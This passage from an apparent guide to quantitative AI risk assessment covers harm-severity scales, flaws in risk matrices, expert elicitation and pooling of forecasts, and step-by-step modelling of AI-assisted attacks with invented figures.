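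CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* leaves severity to future versions of its framework, but other researchers have since defined severity levels numerically. On a scale by MIT FutureTech, which a survey of 272 experts used, a financial loss is "negligible" below $10,000, "minor" up to $1 million, "substantial" up to $100 million and "severe" up to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. For deaths, "substantial" means 1 to 99 and "severe" means 100 to a million, a roughly 10,000-fold range. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a related scale and acknowledges that it misses diffuse harms such as labour displacement, because it rates one incident at a time.

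### The Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI framework

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) give numbers for both scales in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Their six harm severity levels (HSL) start at the following amounts.

| Level | Deaths | Damage | People unemployed for a year or more | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | A bad multi-car crash |
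| HSL-2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | A plane crash |
| HSL-3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | The 9/11 attacks |
| HSL-4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion* | 12 million | The Iraq War |
| HSL-5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000* | The Second World War |
| HSL-6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn enough to live | A third world war |

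*\*Probably misprints. The ratios in the rest of the table suggest about $400 billion and 1 billion people.*

The first three rows treat one death, $10 million of damage and about 300 people out of work for a year or more as equally bad, which values each person's unemployment at roughly $33,000. A labour ministry that thinks long unemployment does more damage than this should change the table before using it. The environmental column, omitted here, lists events such as oil spills and the rapid collapse of an ice sheet but has no entry in tonnes of carbon dioxide, so an analyst would have to rate data-centre emissions by their damage in dollars.

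The severity bands widen towards the top, from a 20-fold range of deaths in HSL-1 to more than 140-fold in HSL-5. Wisakanto and colleagues derive the limits by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55, and so on) and rounding. They argue that the widening reflects how AI harms can cascade through society, which may justify wide bands at the top but not these particular numbers.

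The likelihood levels (LL) are simpler, because each covers a tenfold range. LL-8 runs from 1 in 10 up to certainty, LL-7 from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and so on down to LL-1, which has a lower limit of 1 in 100 million. LL-0 is for probabilities below 1 in a trillion, such as that of someone building a perpetual motion machine. The scale has no level for probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

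To choose a likelihood level, assessors break the scenario into steps. The simplest version has three:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can give real help to someone attacking a water supply, a 2% chance that, if it can, anyone uses it for this within a year, and a 5% chance that such an attempt kills between 700 and 40,000 people (all invented figures). The product is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which is LL-5. A lookup table gives LL-5 combined with HSL-3 a risk level of 4 on a scale from 0 to 9.

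The 5% must be the success rate of attackers who have the model's help, because the rate for attackers in general would probably be too low. The formula covers only misuse. Assessors using the framework are meant to consider accidental failures too, such as a medical chatbot recommending a fatal dose by mistake, but these involve different steps. More detailed models of catastrophic events have many more steps.

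When several people assess the same system, they make independent estimates, compare their reasons where they disagree, and then keep the highest remaining estimate. The summary also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios in each group. These rules guard against missing a danger, but the results are close to upper bounds and would be misleading if used to calculate expected loss. The tool was an early version in initial user testing when the paper appeared, so its accuracy is unknown.

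### How a matrix gets the order wrong

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the standard critique of risk matrices. The matrix below uses invented tenfold bands. Each cell shows the likelihood score multiplied by the severity score, followed by the range of expected losses that the cell covers. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) describes multiplying the two scores as the most common method.

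| Likelihood per year | Severity 1: $10–100 million | Severity 2: $100 million–1 billion | Severity 3: $1–10 billion | Severity 4: $10–100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: 10–100% | **4** ($1–100 million) | **8** ($10 million–1 billion) | **12** ($100 million–10 billion) | **16** ($1–100 billion) |
| 3: 1–10% | **3** ($100,000–10 million) | **6** ($1–100 million) | **9** ($10 million–1 billion) | **12** ($100 million–10 billion) |
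| 2: 0.1–1% | **2** ($10,000–1 million) | **4** ($100,000–10 million) | **6** ($1–100 million) | **8** ($10 million–1 billion) |
| 1: 0.01–0.1% | **1** ($1,000–100,000) | **2** ($10,000–1 million) | **3** ($100,000–10 million) | **4** ($1–100 million) |

*Invented bands, for illustration.*

A risk matrix cell for a 1–10% chance of losing $1–10 billion covers expected losses from $10 million (1% of $1 billion) to $1 billion (10% of $10 billion). The matrix gives two risks in this cell the same priority even if one has 100 times the expected loss of the other. According to Cox, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

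A matrix can also reverse the order of two risks. Suppose risk X has a 1.1% chance of causing a $1.1 billion loss, and risk Y has a 90% chance of causing a $0.9 billion loss. X scores 3 for likelihood and 3 for severity, for a product of 9. Y scores 4 and 2, for a product of 8. The matrix ranks X above Y, although Y's expected loss is $810 million, about 67 times X's expected loss of about $12 million.

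Much of the fault lies in the multiplication. The scores are ordinal, meaning that they give only an order, so a 4 is not twice as much as a 2. On a tenfold scale, a score rises by one each time the quantity becomes ten times larger, which is how a logarithm behaves. Multiplying two quantities is the same as adding their logarithms:

log(probability × loss) = log(probability) + log(loss)

So the scores should be added. X and Y then tie at 6, and every cell with a total of 6 covers the same range of expected losses. If the bands on one axis are wider, that axis needs more weight. With tenfold likelihood bands and hundredfold severity bands, for example, severity should count double. Wall reproduces a US Army matrix that weights likelihood at 0.4 and severity at 0.6, and complains that nobody explains why.

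Adding the scores is better, but the matrix can still rank risks in the wrong order. A risk with a total of 5 can have an expected loss of $100 million, while one with a total of 6 can have an expected loss of only $10 million. The team discarded the information needed to rank them correctly when it put the risks into bands.

### What the colours allow

Cox also worked out which colourings of a matrix make sense. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains the argument, which starts from three modest rules. Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell. A small increase in likelihood and severity should not take a risk straight from green to red. Risks of equal size should have the same colour, at least at the red and green ends.

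For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, only one pattern obeys these rules. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest are yellow. A four-by-four matrix also has only one permissible pattern, with four red cells in the top right. The patterns are this limited because a line joining risks of equal size has to cut through cells. The line slopes downwards across the grid, since a larger loss needs a smaller probability to give the same expected loss, while the edges of cells are horizontal and vertical.

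The green bottom row makes AI catastrophes hard to rate. If the lowest likelihood band is "under 0.1%", it includes probabilities close to zero, so even human extinction has to be green there. Making that cell red would break the rules, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would then outrank much larger risks. It is better to add rows until the bottom one contains only negligible chances. Wisakanto and colleagues do this, and they give a 1-in-50-million chance of a global catastrophe a risk level of 6 out of 9.

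### When a matrix is worse than guessing

Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can do worse than random choice when frequent harms tend to be small and severe harms tend to be rare. In his example, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each is split into a "low" and a "high" half. A risk is rated "low" if both are low and "medium" if only one is high. If likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, a risk with a severity of 0.7 and a likelihood of 0.05 is "medium", and the product of the two is 0.035. A risk with a severity of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.35 is "low", but the product is 0.14, four times as large. In this case every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one, so a manager who used the matrix to pick the larger of the two would always be wrong, while one who picked at random would be right half the time.

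AI risks probably follow this pattern to some extent, since chatbot mistakes are common and usually do little harm, while catastrophes are rare. But a perfect trade-off like the one in Cox's example is unusual. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the problem on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer (the correlation was −0.81), yet the matrix never put a real infection in a higher category than one that posed a larger risk. The researchers found such reversals only after they added artificial infections that fitted the trend in the data.

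This is mildly reassuring, although the test was lenient. Vatanpour and colleagues calculated the "true" risks from the same severity ratings that they used in the matrix, so the test could not detect mistakes in those ratings. They also found that the low-risk category covered a 1,000-fold range. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

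### The case for matrices

The strongest arguments for matrices are practical. Julian Talbot (2018) accepts many of Cox's criticisms but values matrices for keeping workshops focused and producing results quickly. He thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. A hospital considering the risks of an AI diagnostic tool can bring nurses, lawyers and engineers together to list and rate 40 risks in an afternoon, while few hospitals could afford a quantitative model of each one. During the discussion, a nurse might point out that staff ignore the tool's warnings at night, which a statistician working alone could easily miss.

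Defenders also argue that data are too scarce for anything better. Wall replies that a matrix still requires someone to judge a probability and an outcome, and then makes those uncertain judgments less precise. He would rather have experts help build a quantitative model. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) likewise calls for fully quantitative assessment with ranges and probability distributions. Wall is right that scarce data don't favour a matrix over a rough numerical range, but his example, a simulation of earthquake damage, assumes access to engineers, actuaries and geological data that many organisations lack.

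There is little evidence that matrices help. Petroleum engineers who looked for published studies showing that matrices improve decisions found none, according to a summary from SPE, their professional society. Matrices may not communicate risks well either. In the first of two experiments by Sutherland and colleagues, 1,426 people in the UK saw information about imaginary flood risks. Those who saw a standard matrix answered an average of 7.60 of 18 comparison questions correctly, compared with 7.21 for those who read a short paragraph, a difference that was not statistically significant.

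The benefits Talbot describes come mainly from having people discuss the same list of risks. A team can get these benefits without multiplying scores, and it can use the ratings to decide which risks to model properly.

### Repairs

The easiest fix is to print numerical limits on both axes. Labels that show the ratio between levels also help. In their second experiment, with 1,273 people, Sutherland and colleagues compared levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with levels labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, and told everyone that each level was five times as large as the one below. People who saw the second set answered an average of 10.39 of the 18 comparison questions correctly, against 7.61 for the first set. The second set can also be multiplied with roughly valid results, because its labels are proportional to the quantities. For example, 25 × 25 and 125 × 5 both give 625, as they should.

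A team that keeps labels from 1 to 5 can add them where each band spans the same multiple, or use a lookup table like the one by Wisakanto and colleagues, but it should not multiply them. When two risks share a cell and their order matters, the team should compare the underlying estimates.

An uncertain risk should span a range of cells in the matrix. Suppose again that the yearly chance of an AI-enabled attack is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 500, and that the harm would be worth $500 billion. On the scales by Wisakanto and colleagues, the attack is HSL-4 and between LL-4 and LL-6, so the register should list its risk level as 4–6. If the organisation has to act at level 5, this range shows that the risk needs closer study, whereas a single "5" would hide the uncertainty.

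An event that can cause losses of very different sizes, such as a cyberattack, needs a separate entry for each size. Many small harms, however, need to be combined into one entry. According to the international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, users of a matrix cannot add risks together, so no number of "low" risks makes a "medium" one. A company whose AI system slightly harms thousands of people should therefore estimate the total harm and rate that.

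Finally, at least two people should rate a sample of the risks separately, and the team should check how often they agree. Raw agreement can look better than it is, because people who use one rating most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 70% of risks low, 20% medium and 10% high. They would agree 54% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 60% of the risks, Cohen's κ is only 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The team should then review the risks they rated differently and rewrite the definitions that caused the disagreements.

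MIT's tracker uses a language model to rate incidents, and MIT reports that the model agrees with the expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That level of agreement is useful only if the experts agree fairly well. Even perfect agreement does not show that ratings are accurate, since two raters who both overestimate how often cyberattacks succeed can choose the same wrong band.

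## Getting probabilities from experts and forecasters

When there are too few past events to count, a probability has to come from people's judgment. If an analyst simply averaged three specialists' answers, she wouldn't know whether they had understood the question the same way, whether one was repeating another's figure, or whether any had been right about similar questions before. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure that reduces these problems. The analyst writes a precise question, chooses and trains a panel, collects ranges and then best guesses, has the panellists share their reasons, asks them to estimate again, and pools the results.

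### Writing the question

A question is resolvable if people who disagree about AI will still agree on the answer once the deadline has passed. "Will AI cause a serious attack on infrastructure?" is not resolvable, because people could disagree about what "cause" and "serious" mean. The analyst might instead ask, "Before 1 January 2029, will a cyberattack cut off drinking water to at least 100,000 people in the EU for 24 hours, and will a national cybersecurity agency report that the attackers used an AI model?"

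This version is much easier to settle, but it no longer matches what she wants to know. Agencies may never discover that attackers used AI, or may keep it secret, so the answer will be lower than the probability of an attack. A second question can correct for this. If the panel gives the question 2% and thinks agencies would publish half of such cases, the chance of an attack is about 4%. (All the water-supply figures here are invented.)

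Some outcomes have no official record. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026, it asked whether more than half of the panellists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The definition required a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

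Letting a panel decide the outcome can also cause confusion. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched reality. *Introducing LEAP* at first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, an error the institute corrected after readers pointed it out. A forecaster who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20% for "rapid" while giving that scenario no chance.

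### Running the panel

A panel on the water question needs people who understand attackers, water systems and AI models, and probably a few generalists with good forecasting records. It can be small, and one model of AI-assisted cyberattacks relied on just nine experts. The analyst should train the panellists with questions whose answers she knows, asking for a range that they are 90% sure contains each answer. Most people give ranges that are too narrow, and seeing their misses helps many of them widen the next ones.

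For the real question, she should ask for the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, and only then the best guess. People who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it when they set the range.

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is one of two common ways to organise the exchange of reasons. Experts answer separately, a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their estimates over two or more rounds. *Prioritizing risks from AI* explains that the survey of 272 experts that used MIT FutureTech's severity scale was a Delphi study. Anonymity keeps a famous professor from dominating the group. But written summaries make it hard to ask what someone meant, and the answers may converge just because people dislike being outliers.

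The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) allows more conversation and doesn't aim for consensus:

1. Investigate: panellists study the background material and privately give a low, a high and a best estimate.
2. Discuss: a facilitator shows everyone the anonymous estimates, and the group talks through the evidence and any differences in how people read the question.
3. Estimate: everyone privately gives a second set of estimates.
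4. Aggregate: the facilitator combines these mathematically.

On the water question, a security specialist might lower their estimate from 10% to 4% after an engineer explains that most waterworks can switch to manual control. Someone else might go from 0.5% to 3% on realising that a precautionary shutdown would count as cutting off the supply. The first change reflects new evidence, while the second corrects a misreading of the question that would otherwise have looked like a disagreement about risk.

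### Calibration and scoring

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her percentages imply, but calibration alone doesn't make her useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

The Brier score measures accuracy more fully. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

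Brier score = (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

Lower is better. A 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On ForecastBench, a test of forecasting by language models, the best model in October 2025 averaged 0.101, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

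The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance expects to score 0.09 by saying 10% (0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01), but about 0.098 by saying 1% and 0.13 by saying 30%.

Analysts can use such scores to give better forecasters more weight in the final estimate. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation with calibration for AI risks. However, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the field has too few resolved forecasts to calibrate people on long-range questions. Although analysts can find out who is good at predicting next year's benchmark results, they can't do this for predictions of catastrophes.

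### Pooling the answers

The choice of pooling method can matter more than any single expert's answer. Suppose one expert gives an attack a 0.1% chance per year and another gives it 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 1.04%. To calculate the latter, the analyst converts each probability into odds, p / (1 − p), which gives 0.001001 and 0.1111. She then takes the square root of their product (0.01055) and converts it back into a probability.

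If the attack would do $500 billion of damage, the same expert answers give an expected loss of about $25 billion a year by the first method and $5 billion by the second. A precaution that costs $2 billion a year and prevents a fifth of attacks is worth buying only at the higher figure.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the two experts is right and the analyst has no idea which. To her, the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, so her estimate is the average, 5.05%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are making noisy guesses at the same quantity and tend to be wrong by a multiple. If the true figure is 1%, and one guesses ten times too high and the other ten times too low, the geometric mean is roughly right and the arithmetic mean is about five times too high.

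Both methods have weaknesses. The table shows the results of both for three panels, including a real one in which members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the risk of an unintentional biological or chemical disaster.

| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| Samotsvety: 0.8%, 2%, 10% | 4.3% | 2% | 2.6% |
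| One in a billion, 0.1%, 10% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.005% |

Samotsvety published 2.6%. In the last row, one very confident sceptic reduces the geometric mean about 200-fold, and an answer of zero would reduce it to zero. High answers have a similar, though smaller, effect on the arithmetic mean. If 2% of a large panel misread the question and answer 50%, they add one percentage point to the mean, which is 100 times a true risk of 0.01%.

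*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* argues that no single pooled number is credible when experts differ this much, so it keeps the spread of their answers. Its model starts from the answers of reviewers a funder had asked to assess a report on power-seeking AI. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe was about 9%, and a curve the modellers fitted to the answers implies that about 10% of experts would put it above 17%. Anyone recording a pooled estimate should also record this spread. But a government deciding whether to buy a precaution still needs a single probability. For calculating expected loss, the natural choice is the arithmetic mean of the answers, after removing any that come from a misunderstanding.

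### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The best-known attempt to bring such estimates together is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It produced the two estimates of extinction from AI that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the participants. Participants worked through four stages, first alone and later in teams, and the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

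The figures below are median probabilities by 2100. Those for all causes come from Longterm Wiki, and those for AI come from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
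| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% (AI experts) | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

The two sides disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their existing views when no result is likely to embarrass them soon.

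For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute again held a structured debate, this time among 22 people it chose because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, and the debate again moved them very little. The arithmetic mean of the two estimates is about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. Neither group believes either pooled figure, so a register should show the two original estimates.

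### How the AI forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
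| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the last result, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible, and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84. These are bad misses. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 30,000 for all four results, but that treats the results as independent. General progress in AI drives all four, so someone who merely thought fast progress unlikely would miss on all of them.

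The experts' advantage on AI didn't extend to other subjects. Climate experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may simply expect fast progress in their own fields, which was correct for AI and wrong for carbon capture. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy substantially, which is a good reason to use a panel.

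Later forecasts of AI progress were also mostly too slow. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd was more bullish than most, but had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters still gave this only a 5% chance of happening that year, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

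Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a benchmark on which they were too optimistic, and Todd thinks his own prediction for AI companies' revenue may prove too high. He also says that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. An analyst should therefore adjust forecasts of AI capabilities towards faster progress, but shouldn't automatically do the same to forecasts of AI's effects on society.

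### From capabilities to harm

The tournament gave no reason to put more trust in the risk estimates of the participants who predicted benchmarks best, because the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. This was weak evidence, since there were only 38 questions and participants differed little in accuracy. But predicting a disaster also requires different knowledge from predicting a benchmark score. The probability of a biological attack depends on how many people want to carry one out, what materials they can get and how quickly doctors respond, as well as on what AI models can do.

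Conditional questions help separate experts' knowledge of their field from their beliefs about what AI can do. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology and medical experts about human-caused epidemics, their median estimate of the annual risk was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain levels of capability. The experts underestimated what models could already do. A reader who trusts their knowledge of biology can correct for this by using the estimate that matches models' actual capabilities, without surveying the panel again.

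The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar for catastrophes in May and June 2026. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% probability that AI will contribute to the death of more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. On these figures, switching completely from expecting slow progress to expecting rapid progress would raise someone's estimate only about fivefold. The two sides in the earlier collaboration differed by a factor of more than 160, so most of their disagreement must have been about something other than the speed of AI progress, such as whether people could keep control of very capable systems.

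Speed is also only part of the reason for the fivefold difference. Alexander warns that the condition and the outcome in a conditional forecast can share a cause. For example, voters may elect the opposition because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after the election doesn't show that the opposition's victory harmed it. Similarly, rapid AI progress may be more likely if companies are racing and regulators are weak, and those conditions would raise the risk by themselves.

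The usual gap between experts and superforecasters disappears for smaller disasters. The median expert in the same survey gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median member of the public gave 35%. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so superforecasters are evidently not sceptical about AI harm in general.

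Some harm forecasts will also resolve soon enough to test forecasters. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Experts expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress, or $70 billion with rapid progress. A forecaster's record on questions like this would be better evidence of her judgment about cyberattacks than her record on mathematics benchmarks, but it would still be weak evidence of her judgment about extinction.

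### Selection, framing and tiny probabilities

People who worry about AI are more likely to answer surveys about its dangers. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried and put the risk of some disaster at 10%, while the other 800 put it at 1%. The average across all 1,000 is 2.8%. If half of the worried researchers respond but only a tenth of the others do, the average among respondents is 6%. The analyst can reduce this bias by choosing panellists on written criteria before learning their views, paying them for their time, and reporting how many refused. The worried people may still be right, since some of them may be worried because they have studied the problem for longer.

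Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers substantially. Sarma and colleagues report that framing the same definition of advanced AI differently moves the expected arrival date by 10 to 15 years. In a public survey alongside the 2022 tournament, answers about extinction differed by orders of magnitude depending on whether people gave a percentage or gave odds after seeing examples of other rare risks. Experts are probably less easily swayed, but they may still have been influenced by the tournament's background material, which listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. An analyst should show panellists such figures only after they have given their first estimates, and should split a large panel to test at least two wordings.

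Tiny probabilities are the hardest to elicit. A form that accepts only whole percentages forces someone who believes the probability is 0.01% to enter either 0% or 1%, and the second is 100 times too high. Asking for "1 in how many?" avoids this, and so does a scale on which each step is ten times the last. Comparisons with familiar risks help people see what 1 in 10,000 means, although they can pull answers towards the examples. With all these methods, forecasters still lack feedback on whether their estimates were accurate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, consider ordinary tournaments badly suited to extreme risks because results come slowly and short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find. It is usually better to ask experts about the separate steps that lead to a disaster, where the probabilities are larger and some evidence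 exists.

### Language models as forecasters

An analyst can now add AI systems to the panel. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation.

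A contest with current human forecasts supports the same conclusion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and the remaining lead was far from statistically significant. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so adding weak forecasters to a pool can make it worse.

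These results are stronger evidence than those from tests in which models "predict" past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that information about the outcome often leaks into such tests, for instance through a search result updated after the event.

AI forecasters' success on ordinary questions may not carry over to AI risk. According to Alexander, they have underestimated AI progress just as human forecasters have, and they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute is now studying their causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real catastrophe.

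Language models are already useful for checking a panel's work. A model can answer twenty wordings of the water question within minutes, so the analyst can see whether the phrasing matters before she takes up the experts' time. It can also look for reports of past attacks that the panel has missed. If she includes its estimates in the pool, she should count twenty answers from one model as one panellist's, because they come from the same training and probably share the same mistakes.

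## Modelling a catastrophic event step by step

A panel can estimate the probability of each step in a disaster more easily than the probability of the whole disaster, but someone then has to combine the estimates. Engineers have done this for nuclear reactors since the Rasmussen study, and a few research groups are now trying it for AI-assisted attacks. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication, but it is much harder to decide which steps to include and work out how they depend on one another.

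### Trees, networks and simulation

Suppose a hospital wants to know how likely a cyberattack is to cut it off from its patient records for more than a day (all the hospital figures are invented). A fault tree starts from that outcome and works backwards to its causes. The hospital loses access if attackers lock the live system and the backups fail. The backups fail if the attackers reach them or if they were already faulty. The analyst needs two rules:

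P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If attackers have a 30% chance of reaching the backups, and the backups have a separate 20% chance of being faulty, the backups fail 44% of the time (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06). If attackers have a 10% chance per year of locking the live system, the hospital has a 4.4% chance per year of losing access.

An event tree runs forwards, from the attack to its possible consequences. Once attackers have locked the live system, the backups work 56% of the time and the hospital loses $1 million. When the backups fail, specialists recover the files within a week in a quarter of cases, and the hospital loses $3 million. Otherwise it loses $20 million. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives these three outcomes yearly probabilities of 5.6%, 1.1% and 3.3%, respectively. The analyst now has the scenarios, probabilities and losses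 that Kaplan and Garrick ask for, and an expected loss of about $750,000 a year.

These results are wrong if two steps share a cause. For example, a hospital with a weak IT department is easier to break into and also more likely to have bad backups. A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each event or condition in it has a probability for every state of its causes. Suppose half of hospitals have weak IT, with an 18% chance of an attack and a 70% chance that the backups fail, and in the other half these chances are 2% and 18%. The averages are still 10% and 44%, but the chance of both happening is 6.5%, not the 4.4% found by multiplying the averages. The analyst can also reason from effects to causes. If attackers have locked a hospital's system, that hospital probably has weak IT, so the chance that its backups fail is 65%.

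Monte Carlo simulation accounts for uncertainty in the numbers by letting the analyst enter a range for each step instead of a single value. A computer picks a random value from every range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst can then count how often the loss exceeds any amount.

### How modest changes multiply

For a crime that many people attempt, the expected yearly loss is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes per year, times the chance of success, times the damage per success. The figures below are again invented.

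| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 30 | × 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6% | 12.6% | × 2.1 |
| Damage per success | $0.5 million | $0.6 million | × 1.2 |
| Expected loss per year | $60 million | $340 million | × 5.67 |

Modest help from AI with each step of an attack can more than double the attack's overall chance of success. Suppose an attack has three steps that must all succeed, with chances of 30%, 40% and 50%. Multiplying these gives the attack a 6% chance of success. If AI raises the chances to 42%, 50% and 60%, the overall chance rises to 12.6%.

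The analyst can also work out how much each factor contributes to the increase. Because the factors multiply, each one's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of the logarithms. The success rate accounts for 43% of the increase, the number of attackers and the number of attempts for 23% each, and the damage for 11%. A safeguard that brought the success rate back down to 6% would reduce the expected loss from $340 million to $162 million.

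### SaferAI's six steps

The most detailed attempt to do this for AI comes from SaferAI, the non-profit where Touzet works. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. The analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. Their cyber examples give 560 combinations, and they keep a small set of realistic ones that differ from each other.
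2. Break each scenario into the four factors in the table above, and break the chance of success into steps that must all succeed.
3. Estimate every factor without AI, using records of past attacks and an expert's review.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do. SaferAI uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
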